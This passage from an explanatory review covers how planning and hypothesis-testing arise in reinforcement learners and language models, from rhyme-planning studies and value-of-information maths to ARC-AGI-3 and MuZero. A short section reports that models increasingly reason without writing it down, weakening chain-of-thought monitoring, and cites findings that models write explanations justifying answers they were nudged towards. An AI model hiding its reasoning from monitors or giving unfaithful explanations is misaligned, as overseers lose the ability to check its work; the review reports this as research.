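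They think planning is hard to learn, so a model may learn it only after exhausting easier ways to improve. Learning from existing text may also reduce the need for planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the text still contains "an", so the model can go on to predict "accountant". A model that trains on its own output has to continue from the wrong article, so trial-and-error training may encourage planning more.

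### Planning or improvising

Given the same line about the carrot, Google's 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, concluded that it had improvised. They count a feature as part of a plan only if it represents a later word, and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes some of the tokens between that one and the later word, and stops the later word from appearing. No feature met all these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

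The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python numbers 1. Features for the later "1" were already active when the model was about to write a comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. Across 60 programming problems that it could solve, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. A version without the final training in following instructions also planned, but less effectively, so the final training seems to have improved an existing ability.

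In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in far more models. They tested 23, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines ending in one sound and first lines ending in the other. Adding this difference at a single point, usually the last word of the first line, generally changed the rhyme of the second line. To test whether the earlier words of the second line had also changed to fit the new rhyme, they deleted the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model supply the missing word. It produced a word with the new rhyme about as often as it produced the original rhyme for lines written without the added difference.

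These results are hard to reconcile with the Qwen-3 couplets and with Gemma-2-2B's improvised "habit". The studies disagree partly because they define a plan differently. Maar and colleagues count preparing to end on a sound such as "-ight", whereas Nainani and colleagues look for a particular word. Where researchers make the change also matters. Altering the last word of the first line may only make the model continue as if that line had ended differently. This can show that a rhyme influences the words leading up to it, but not that the model has already chosen the word it will end on. Still, Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen find that the effects grow with model size.

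### Where the plan is held and how far it reaches

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a clear case of information that a probe can read but the model does not use. They tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line from activity at the line break before it. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme.

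Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match. Replacing its activity at the best layer produced the other rhyme 63% of the time. In this model, rhyme information passes from the last word of the first line to the line break about halfway through the layers, and five small components account for most of the transfer. The other models kept drawing rhyme information from the last word, and changing their activity at the line break had almost no effect. If Ma and Rui had used only probes, they might have concluded that all three of the largest models had a plan at the line break.

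In ordinary text, the probes could predict very little of the upcoming text. By eight tokens ahead, they did no better than guesses based on how common each word is. In the couplets, the rhyme was also about eight tokens away, but the probes predicted it well. A model apparently holds information about distant words when the text requires it.

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue that a model plans further ahead as it writes. They had two models produce lists of 60 "random" adult heights, and tried to predict later numbers from the models' earlier activity. Predictions eight tokens ahead were poor at first, but by the end of the list they explained nearly 80% of the variation for one model and almost all of it for the other. The researchers suggest that a model is less certain how to continue text written by people,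 and settles on a plan as its own text accumulates.

Hanna and Ameisen's example of even numbers is a reason for caution here. Yan and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, which can lead a model to repeat itself, and a repetitive list would be easy to predict even if the model had no plan. Yan and colleagues also didn't alter the model's activity to see whether the later numbers changed, so their result is evidence that those numbers are predictable but not yet that the model planned them.

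### Planning in written reasoning

A language model can also write out its plan before it answers. A model controlling the maze robot, for example, might write that the left corridor leads to spoiled food and the right one to food worth 0.6, and then turn right. This is visible planning, provided the written comparison determines the turn.

Training by reward can encourage such writing without examples of good plans. In the simplest case, the developer rewards only a correct final answer. As in the policy-gradient method, everything the model wrote before a rewarded answer becomes more likely, so over many problems it learns to write the kinds of steps that help. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results with such reasoning models to a project in mid-2023. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, sometimes stops and corrects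 itself in its written reasoning. Bush and colleagues compare this with how their Sokoban network revises its routes.

A model can also work out more when it writes out its reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that spends constant time on each token can't do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues accept that this applies to unwritten planning too, but reply that a model could still plan in simpler ways, as people do when they speak. Writing gives the model more computation with every token and lets it use intermediate results in later steps, much as the Sokoban network benefits from standing still.

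The written comparison may not determine the answer, though. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), who nudged models towards a wrong answer and found that the models often wrote explanations justifying it. In such cases the answer probably came first and shaped the reasoning. Researchers can test this as they would test a plan inside a network, by changing the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too.

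Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to examine GPT-OSS-20B's internal state before and after it wrote its reasoning about how to cross a grid. Before the reasoning, they could decode a rough map of the grid and several of the upcoming moves. Afterwards, they could decode the next move more clearly but the broader information less clearly. Some information about a route was therefore present before the model wrote anything, though the probes alone can't show that the model used it.

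The model mixed planning with something like habit. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A planner with an accurate model of the task would have had no reason to move towards it. Perhaps the model had learned from its training text that keys are usually worth having.

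### Longer reasoning without writing

The largest models now do a good deal of reasoning that they don't write down. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people follow what these systems are doing are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, while the limit for earlier models in the tests was about 6 minutes.

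OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower *perplexity* after their initial training, meaning that they predict the next token better, are better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to a network's design also improve this ability. This fits the Qwen-3 results, where unwritten planning also improved with model size, without any training aimed at it.

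A hard mathematics problem may take many steps of calculation without requiring the solver to compare courses of action. The results therefore show that models can do more hidden work, but not how much of that work is planning. The studies that traced plans for rhymes and articles mostly used far smaller models, so Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning several tokens ahead is rare may not hold for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

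## Acting in order to test a hypothesis

After someone secretly swapped the far ends of the corridors, the planning robot found spoiled food on the right, but its model gave it no reason to check the left corridor. The robot would have had a reason if it had allowed for its model being wrong. Suppose it stores two explanations of the bad run: either someone swapped the far ends, or someone put spoiled food in both rooms.

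| Next turn | Result if the corridors are swapped | Result if both rooms have spoiled food |
|---|---|---|
| right | spoiled food | spoiled food |
| left | good food worth 0.6 | spoiled food |

Turning right again can't settle the matter, because both explanations predict the same result. Turning left can.

### Watching, random trials and tests

A robot tests a hypothesis when it turns left *because* its two explanations predict different things there. A robot that learns from whatever happens will revise its explanations after each run, but it doesn't choose its turns to test them. If it keeps turning right, it will find spoiled food every time and never discover the swap. A robot that makes some choices at random will eventually turn left, but it may also waste random choices on turns whose results it could have predicted.

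Bayes' rule shows why such a test requires a prediction under each hypothesis. If the robot takes action $a$ and gets result $x$, its odds between two hypotheses change as follows:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid x,a)}{P(H_2 \mid x,a)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(x \mid H_1, a)}{P(x \mid H_2, a)}$$

If both hypotheses make the result equally likely, the last factor is 1 and the robot learns nothing about which is true. To choose a good test, the robot has to work out this factor for each possible result before it acts. A cached value doesn't help, because it is a single forecast of reward, and the robot needs a separate forecast of the result under each hypothesis.

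Sometimes no amount of watching can establish which hypothesis is true. Suppose a door opens whenever a light is on. The light might open the door, or a hidden timer might control both, and the robot would observe the same thing either way. If the robot switches the light on itself, the two hypotheses predict different results. Switching it on at random times works too, because the timer can't be controlling the robot's choices. Randomised medical trials rely on the same principle, but the doctors running them choose to randomise in order to find out whether the drug works.

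### What a test is worth

A test also has a cost, since the robot could have spent the time collecting food. In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected gain from acting after an observation compared with acting without it:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid x]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here $U(a)$ is the payoff from action $a$. The first term is the average payoff if the robot sees the result $x$ and then takes the best action given $x$. The second is the payoff from the best action it could choose now.

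Imagine a robot with two levers. Lever A always pays 0.6. Lever B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal odds, and one pull is enough to find out which. On any single pull B looks worse, because its expected payment is only 0.5. Over ten pulls, staying with A yields 6.0. If the robot pulls B first, it has two equally likely futures:

- B pays, and the robot keeps pulling it, for a total of 10.
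- B doesn't pay, and the robot switches to A for the other nine pulls, for a total of $0 + 9 \times 0.6 = 5.4$.

The average is 7.7, so testing B is worth 1.7 more than staying with A.

The same calculation works for any number of pulls $n$. Testing first yields

$$0.5\,n + 0.5 \times 0.6\,(n-1) = 0.8\,n - 0.3$$

and staying with A yields $0.6\,n$. Testing is better when $0.2\,n$ is greater than 0.3, which means from two pulls on. With two pulls, testing yields 1.3 and staying yields 1.2, while with one pull the figures are 0.5 and 0.6. The test costs 0.1 on the first pull, on average, and knowing what B pays is worth $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ on every later pull. A single later pull therefore more than covers the cost.

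With many pulls left, even an unpromising lever can be worth testing. Testing B is better when $p$, the chance that it pays, is greater than $3/(2n+3)$. This threshold is about 0.13 for ten pulls and 0.015 for a hundred.

A robot that explores at random does much worse. Suppose it normally pulls A but makes one choice in ten by tossing a coin between the levers. It has only a 40% chance of trying B in ten pulls, and it keeps making random choices after finding out B's reward. Even if it learns everything from its first pull of B, it averages only about 6.3.

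The value of information also differs from its amount. The robot might have another lever, C, that gives a reward of either 0.1 every time or 0.5 every time, with equal odds. Pulling C resolves one bit of uncertainty, the same as pulling B, but the robot would go back to A either way, so the information is worth nothing. A system that seeks out whatever it is most uncertain about might still pull C. R-max, which assumes that untried actions give the maximum reward, would pull C too, and would also try B with only one pull left.

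### Chernoff's choice of the next experiment

A robot can learn everything about lever B from one pull, but when results depend partly on chance, it has to decide after each result which test to run next and when to stop. The American statistician Herman Chernoff analysed this problem in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959).

Suppose that a feeding machine is either sound or faulty, and the robot can press its button lightly or hard.

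| Test | Chance of a pellet if sound | Chance of a pellet if faulty |
|---|---|---|
| light press | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| hard press | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Chernoff measured how well a test $e$ separates a true hypothesis $\theta$ from a rival $\varphi$ by the average evidence it gives against the rival:

$$I(\theta,\varphi;e) = \sum_x P(x \mid \theta, e)\,\ln\frac{P(x \mid \theta, e)}{P(x \mid \varphi, e)}$$

If the machine is sound, a light press gives 0.51 units of evidence on average and a hard press gives 0.37. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 6.9 units, or roughly 14 light presses or 19 hard ones. A sound machine often delivers a pellet after a light press and a faulty one rarely does, so each pellet from a light press multiplies the odds that the machine is sound by five. If the machine is faulty, the two averages are reversed and the hard press is the better test.

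So the best test depends on which hypothesis is true, which the robot does not yet know. Chernoff's solution was to treat the best-supported hypothesis as true, run the test that best separates it from its rivals, and reconsider after each result. With several rivals, the procedure concentrates on the one hardest to rule out, mixing tests if necessary. It stops when the evidence is strong enough relative to the cost of another observation. Chernoff proved that as this cost approaches zero, no other procedure has a substantially lower total cost. The proof is less informative about short investigations, in which the leading hypothesis may be wrong much of the time.

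### Feldbaum's dual control

Chernoff's experimenter only has to reach the right conclusion, but a robot usually has to do its job while it learns. In papers on "dual control" from 1960 onwards, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that actions in this situation both direct the system towards its goal and reveal how the system responds.

Suppose a robot is 1 metre to the right of a line it should follow. There is a 50% chance that its steering wires are crossed, in which case trying to move 0.1 metres left moves it 0.1 metres right. The robot takes two steps, and after each one it receives a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the line.

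If the robot considers only the next step, it should do nothing. Steering by an amount $u$ gives an average penalty of

$$\tfrac12(1+u)^2 + \tfrac12(1-u)^2 = 1 + u^2$$

which is lowest when $u$ is 0. If it applies the same reasoning to the second step, its total penalty is 2, and it never finds out about the wires. But if it steers by 0.1 on the first step, its penalty is 1.21 or 0.81, an average of 1.01. It then knows how the wires run, and on the second step it can return exactly to the line. Its total penalty is 1.01, about half as much.

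A small movement is enough here because the robot can measure its position perfectly. If the wheels also slipped unpredictably, the robot would have to steer harder to detect the effect, and the test would take more effort.

### Planning over one's own beliefs

In principle, one method can solve both the lever problem and the steering problem. The robot treats its beliefs as part of its situation. At the levers, for example, "ten pulls left, B unknown" and "nine pulls left, B pays" are different situations, and pulling B leads from one to the other. The robot can then use the look-ahead equation on pairs of a situation $s$ and a belief $b$:

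$$V(s,b) = \max_a \sum_x P(x \mid s,a,b)\,\big[R + \gamma\, V(s',b')\big]$$

Each result $x$ consists of a reward $R$ and a new situation $s'$, and $b'$ is the robot's belief after seeing that result. Researchers call this the *Bayes-adaptive* problem. Its solution needs no separate rule for exploring, because a test is an action that leads to a more useful belief. The robot tests exactly as much as is worthwhile given its initial belief.

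The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. Suppose a robot has ten levers, each of which gives a reward or doesn't, by chance, and the robot records only how often each lever has done each. After 100 pulls it could have about $5 \times 10^{21}$ different records, each of which may call for a different next pull. The British mathematician John Gittins found a shortcut for cases where the pulls continue forever and later rewards count for less: calculate one number for each lever separately, then pull the lever with the highest number. But the shortcut depends on each pull leaving the other levers unchanged. In a maze, a move changes which options come next, so the shortcut doesn't apply in general.

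Designers therefore use approximations. In *Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, the robot picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. With levers A and B, the robot has an even chance of testing B on each pull until it knows the answer, and it averages about 7.5 over ten pulls.

Thompson sampling can miss actions that are useful only for the information they provide. Suppose that one of eight levers pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and that a robot can use one pull to read a sign saying which one pays. Over ten pulls, reading the sign first yields 9, while trying the levers in turn yields 6.5 on average. A robot using Thompson sampling never reads the sign, because it always acts as though it already knows which lever pays, in which case reading the sign would waste a pull. To recognize the sign's value, a robot has to consider several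 hypotheses at once.

### Learning to experiment from rewards

A system might also learn a good testing strategy by trial and error, without solving the Bayes-adaptive problem. Suppose a network with some memory plays thousands of ten-pull sessions, each with a new lever B, and training rewards the total for the session. Sessions in which the network pulls B first and then uses the result average 7.7 instead of 6.0, so a policy-gradient method will make this sequence more likely. If training rewarded each pull only for its own payment, the network would learn to stay with A.

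This approach is called *meta-reinforcement learning*. In two influential 2016 papers, Jane Wang and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*) and Yan Duan and colleagues (*RL²*) trained networks on many related tasks and then fixed their connection strengths. The networks still improved during a new task because their internal activity carried information from one action to the next. Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues (2020) found that such networks behaved almost like an ideal planner over beliefs on lever problems small enough to solve exactly. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave a network small systems of linked variables to investigate, and it learned to choose informative interventions and use what they revealed.

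These results show that trial and error can produce experimenting behaviour, but the behaviour may not depend on any prediction made at the time. In the lever task, a network could get 7.7 by storing three reactions: pull B first, stay with B if it gives a reward, and otherwise pull A. Training would have reinforced testing B because it led to more reward, and the trained network would just carry out the test.

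An experimenter could tell the difference with a variation on the devaluation test, either by telling the network that it has only one pull or by raising lever A's payment to 1.2. A system that calculates the value of the information will stop testing B, whereas a system with the three stored reactions will continue. If the training had included many session lengths and payments, the experimenter would have to find a change that the training didn't cover, or examine the network's internal activity.

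### Learning to experiment by imitation

A system could perhaps learn to experiment only from records of what others did, though this is less obvious. The records can't show what a lever does if nobody has pulled it, but they may contain a strategy for finding out, which the system can use once it is able to act.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert that first experimented on a set of variables to find out which affected which, and then used what it had learned to reach a goal. The networks took no actions of their own during training. When they were later allowed to act, they experimented, discovered causal links that had never appeared in the training data, and used them. In a more complex simulated environment, written explanations helped the networks learn what the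 experiments were for. Language models could also pick up an experimental strategy from a few examples in their instructions, if the examples included reasoning and explanations.

The study weakens a common argument against language models, that systems trained to predict existing text can learn only correlations. Text contains many accounts of people testing ideas, and a model can apply this method to a new question if it is allowed to intervene. But a network that imitates experiments could also be using stored reactions, like the network at the levers. Generalising to new causal links shows that the network learned more than a list of facts, but not that it chose its tests by comparing what each would reveal.

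### Language models in causal experiments

In 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues had small language models choose between levers with uncertain rewards (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*). The models tended to settle early on whichever lever had given the best rewards so far. They often described a sensible rule for exploring and then failed to follow it. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more.

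In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues tested language models on a task from child psychology. A machine lights up when certain objects are on it, and the player has to work out which ones matter. Some rules require only one of the right objects, while others require a combination. The models were much better at the single-object rules, and adults showed a similar bias.

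In this task, a player can go wrong by overlooking a hypothesis. Suppose a player tries three objects one at a time and the machine stays dark. If the player considers only single-object rules, there is nothing left to test. A player who also considers pairs will see that putting all three on the machine together would distinguish "some pair works" from "nothing works". GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the models' bias by having them list possible rules explicitly and eliminate those the evidence ruled out.

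A third study, *BoxingGym* by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, scored experiments by how much information they were expected to give. GPT-4o, a leading model of the previous year, struggled to design experiments and to explain the results. Giving it an explicit statistical model did not reliably help.

All these models are now old. Later test designers have tried to stop models from relying on general knowledge. *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes virtual worlds that resemble simple physics, biology and chemistry but follow different laws. Its test agent, Albert, has to select hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results until it thinks it has found all the laws.

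### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with a human baseline, so needless experiments lower the score. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline.

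When the benchmark launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) gave the scores as 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published that May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. Then in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores from December:

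| Model | Standard set-up | Hidden reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the columns suggests how much experimenting depends on memory. An agent that loses track of which explanations it has ruled out may have to test them again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same dependence in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it retained its reasoning and could condense a long history. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

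Several successful systems test hypotheses explicitly. In Zeng and colleagues' system, a language model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against everything observed so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this system and 13.33% without it, although the higher score was helped by a second attempt at games that went badly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests hypotheses with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. It has no separately trained policy for exploring, so its experiments come from the language model's general abilities and the procedure around it.

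GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even when it succeeded. In one set-up where the model could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze with guards, extended it when it met moving patrols, and wrote a second program to compare its predictions with what happened.

This is strong evidence that current models can discover unfamiliar rules efficiently. It is weaker evidence about how they choose individual actions, since a model could also save moves by guessing the rules well or planning an efficient route once it knew them. Researchers could isolate active testing by listing the explanations in a model's notes and checking whether its next action distinguishes between them better than other actions would. The games also don't pose the problem that Chernoff studied, because their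 rules don't involve chance and one contrary result can eliminate a hypothesis for good.

### Choosing good experiments and stopping too soon

AI research is a less tidy setting, with noisy results and expensive experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test proposed each experiment and interpreted its result, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each run ended when it had used 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or when 120 hours had passed. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each.

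The measure is the computing needed to reach a given score. An experimenter that reaches the expert's score with half the computing has a multiplier of 2. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 43% as much computing as the best expert. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months, so the recent gains are mostly in reaching good results with less computing.

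A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported less favourable results from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch's own work met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, which included work such as planning research projects. The leading models in that round met about two-thirds of the grading criteria.

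Both findings can be right, because they concern different decisions. In TasteVal the problem is fixed, each attempt gets a score, and the model has to keep choosing experiments until the budget is gone. In Epoch's tasks, a model has to decide for itself whether its first answer is good enough and whether another attempt would be worth the effort. A model could be excellent at choosing between experiments and still stop too early. The studies also used different models and different human standards, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

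The lever example suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the first attempt is lever A and an untried alternative is lever B. With ten pulls left, B is worth trying if it has more than about a 13% chance of being better. A model that overrates its first attempt might put that chance at 5% and stop, which would be the right decision given that estimate. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Researchers could test it by giving the models an external score and a fixed number of attempts on Epoch's tasks. If the models then caught up with the employees, their main weakness would be in deciding whether to experiment. If they didn't, they would probably lack some other skill the tasks require.

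## What must be added to a learner to make it plan

Engineers can turn the Q-learning robot into the planning robot by adding one part at a time. Each part helps the robot handle some changes, such as spoiled food or a blocked corridor, but not others. Comparing the intermediate designs therefore shows which part provides which ability.

### Rehearsing between real steps

The simplest addition is a world model that the robot uses for practice. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a family of such designs called Dyna. After each real step, the version based on Q-learning works as follows:

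1. It applies the Q-learning rule to what has just happened.
2. It records in its model where the action led and what reward it earned.
3. It picks other situations and actions, looks up in the model what would follow, and applies the same rule to each imagined step.

Like the rehearsing robot described earlier, a Dyna robot does all its looking ahead between choices.

Sutton tested a closely related version in a 6-by-9 grid maze. Without imagined steps, the system had learned only the last move before the goal by the middle of its second trip. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had worked out good moves for much of the maze by then, and it generally followed the shortest route by its fourth trip.

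After the news about room A, three imagined trips down the left corridor are enough to make a Dyna robot turn right, as long as its model uses each food's current value. But Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) note in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that Dyna does no better than ordinary Q-learning if it has too little time to rehearse.

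Rehearsal also can't reveal anything that the model leaves out. In one of Sutton's experiments, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and the ordinary Dyna systems never found it because their models still had a wall there. Sutton fixed this by adding a bonus of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ to the reward for any action that the system hadn't tried in the real environment for $n$ steps. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the bonus is 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000. The system with the bonus found the shortcut, although its extra exploring had slightly lowered its rate of reward before the shortcut opened. A bonus like this would eventually have sent the planning robot back to the left corridor after someone secretly swapped the far ends.

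### Separating where actions lead from what is wanted

A robot can also respond to the news without rehearsing, if it stores its long-run predictions separately from its rewards. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, does this. For each action $a$ in situation $s$, the robot stores how much time it can expect to spend in every other situation $\tilde s$ afterwards, with later visits counting for less:

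$$M(s,a,\tilde s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} = \tilde s]\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the robot is in $\tilde s$ at that step and 0 otherwise. To value an action, the robot multiplies each of these numbers by the reward $R$ in that situation and adds up the results, so $V = M \cdot R$.

| Turn | Stored prediction for room A | Stored prediction for room B | Value before the news | Value after the news |
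|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

Once the robot changes the reward for room A to 0, it turns right on its next run, without searching and without a record of individual steps. *Reward Bases* shows why the multiplication gives the right answer. Let $T$ be the table of one-step transition probabilities under the current policy. The return is $R + \gamma T R + \gamma^2 T^2 R + \dots$, and factoring out $R$ gives $(I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots)R$. The part in brackets is the version of $M$ that also counts the starting situation. A robot can learn $M$ with a temporal difference error like the Q-learner's, except that it needs a separate error for each situation.

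This robot can choose wrongly when routes change. Suppose both foods are good, and the experimenter swaps the far ends of the corridors, then lets the robot walk down each corridor without starting from the junction. The robot learns that the left corridor now leads to room B. But its prediction for turning left at the junction is stored separately and still contains room A, so it turns left and misses the better food. Russek and colleagues found the same weakness in simulation. Their learner passed a version of Tolman's latent learning test, but after discovering a barrier on its usual route, it went back to the start and headed for the barrier again, whereas a full planner took the detour.

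The stored predictions also depend on the robot's past policy. Suppose the left corridor ended in a second junction, with room A on one side and an empty room C on the other. A robot that always chose room A would predict spending no time in room C. If someone then put a large reward in room C, the robot would multiply the value of that reward by zero when choosing at the first junction.

People seem to combine stored predictions with planning. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Ida Momennejad's group in which people learned two sequences, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. The experimenters then swapped either the payments or the routes to them, and showed people only the later parts of the sequences. After either change, a planner should adjust its choice of starting point and a model-free learner should not. People adjusted to both changes, but did significantly better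 when the payments had changed. They also did worse when the new reward was in a place that their old policy had avoided, which counts against the simpler explanation that people plan but learn about rewards faster than routes.

Stored predictions can help with a new goal. In an example from Carvalho and colleagues, a robot predicts that opening the fridge will give it milk and opening the drawer will give it a fork. When told to get milk, it opens the fridge. If the new goal is a weighted mixture of goals the robot has trained on, this method does at least as well as the best of its old policies, but it may miss a better policy that combines steps from several of them.

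### Searching at the moment of choice

A robot can use a changed route at once only if it can predict single steps and link those predictions when it chooses. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learns to make the predictions and then searches with them. Its predecessor AlphaZero already searched in this way, but its programmers gave it the rules of chess and Go. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MuZero's main advance as no longer needing to be given the rules.

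MuZero has three learned functions. One turns recent observations into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the next internal state and the reward. The last estimates how good an internal state is and which actions look promising there. At each choice, MuZero runs many simulations from the current state. Each one follows a path through the tree of futures explored so far, adds one new action at the end, and uses the predicted result to update the averages along the path. To decide which branch to follow, it picks the action with the highest total of

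$$\hat Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $\hat Q(a)$ is the average return predicted so far for action $a$, $\pi(a)$ is the probability the network gives it, $N$ is the number of simulations through this point, $n(a)$ is how many of those took action $a$, and $c$ is a constant. This is a simple form of the rule, and versions differ in detail. The second term is large for actions that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. MuZero then chooses its action based on how often the search chose each one.

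MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and the results of its own searches, but not future observations, so its model only has to be accurate about what affects the score.

This is a drawback in the two-room maze. Like an R-max robot, a MuZero robot learns about rewards only from its runs, so even a careful search after the test outside the maze would lead it to turn left.

Some newer planners receive their goal only when they start planning. LeWorldModel, for example, learns to predict from recorded pixels and actions, without rewards. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) explains how it then plans towards a picture of the desired result. The planner converts the picture into an internal state $z_g$, predicts the final state $\hat z$ for many action sequences, and looks for the sequence with the smallest $\|\hat z - z_g\|^2$, the squared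 distance between the two states. After a few actions, it takes a new observation and replans.

A habit can also supply the skills for reaching new goals. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) designed a simulated robot whose actions depend on a small set of internal numbers, called its intention. In habitual mode, the robot draws these numbers at random, and training makes the resulting actions rewarding. In goal-directed mode, it searches for numbers that lead it to predict the desired observation. The same network produces the movements in both modes, so the robot can pursue a new goal without more training.

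### Deciding when to search

A robot with cached values and a search procedure needs a rule for choosing between them. Daw, Niv and Dayan propose in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that a rat acts on the less uncertain estimate. In their theory, each mechanism keeps a distribution of plausible values for an action instead of a single number, and the variance of that distribution measures the uncertainty.

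Search makes better use of limited experience, because one observation can affect the values of all the actions that lead to it. But every step of search adds some computational error. Looking up a cached value adds none, though the value takes longer to learn. Because the world may change, both mechanisms also give less weight to old experience, and their estimates never become certain.

A simple formula shows how this can turn an action into a habit. Suppose that after $n$ relevant experiences the cached value has a variance of $0.4/n + 0.01$, and a search of $d$ steps has a variance of $0.1/n + 0.01d$. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the main results with rats:

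- Pressing the lever is two steps from the food. Search has the lower variance for the first 30 experiences, and then the cached value takes over.
- Pushing open the flap is one step from the food. Search always has the lower variance, so this action stays sensitive to the food's value.
- If only the last 40 experiences count and the rat divides them between two actions, it has 20 for each. That is too few for a habit, so the rat keeps searching.

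The rule bases reliability on past experience, so it can fail when search would help most. A well-practised rat has a precise cached value for pressing the lever, and that value stays precise after the food has made the rat ill, even though it is now too high.

The theory uses computational error to represent the limits of search, but search also takes time and energy. Daw and colleagues point out that a system could decide after each search step whether another is worth the effort, and use a cached value if it isn't. Designers can also train a system to make this decision. In *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), a separate policy learns how many simulations a planner should run while the game continues.

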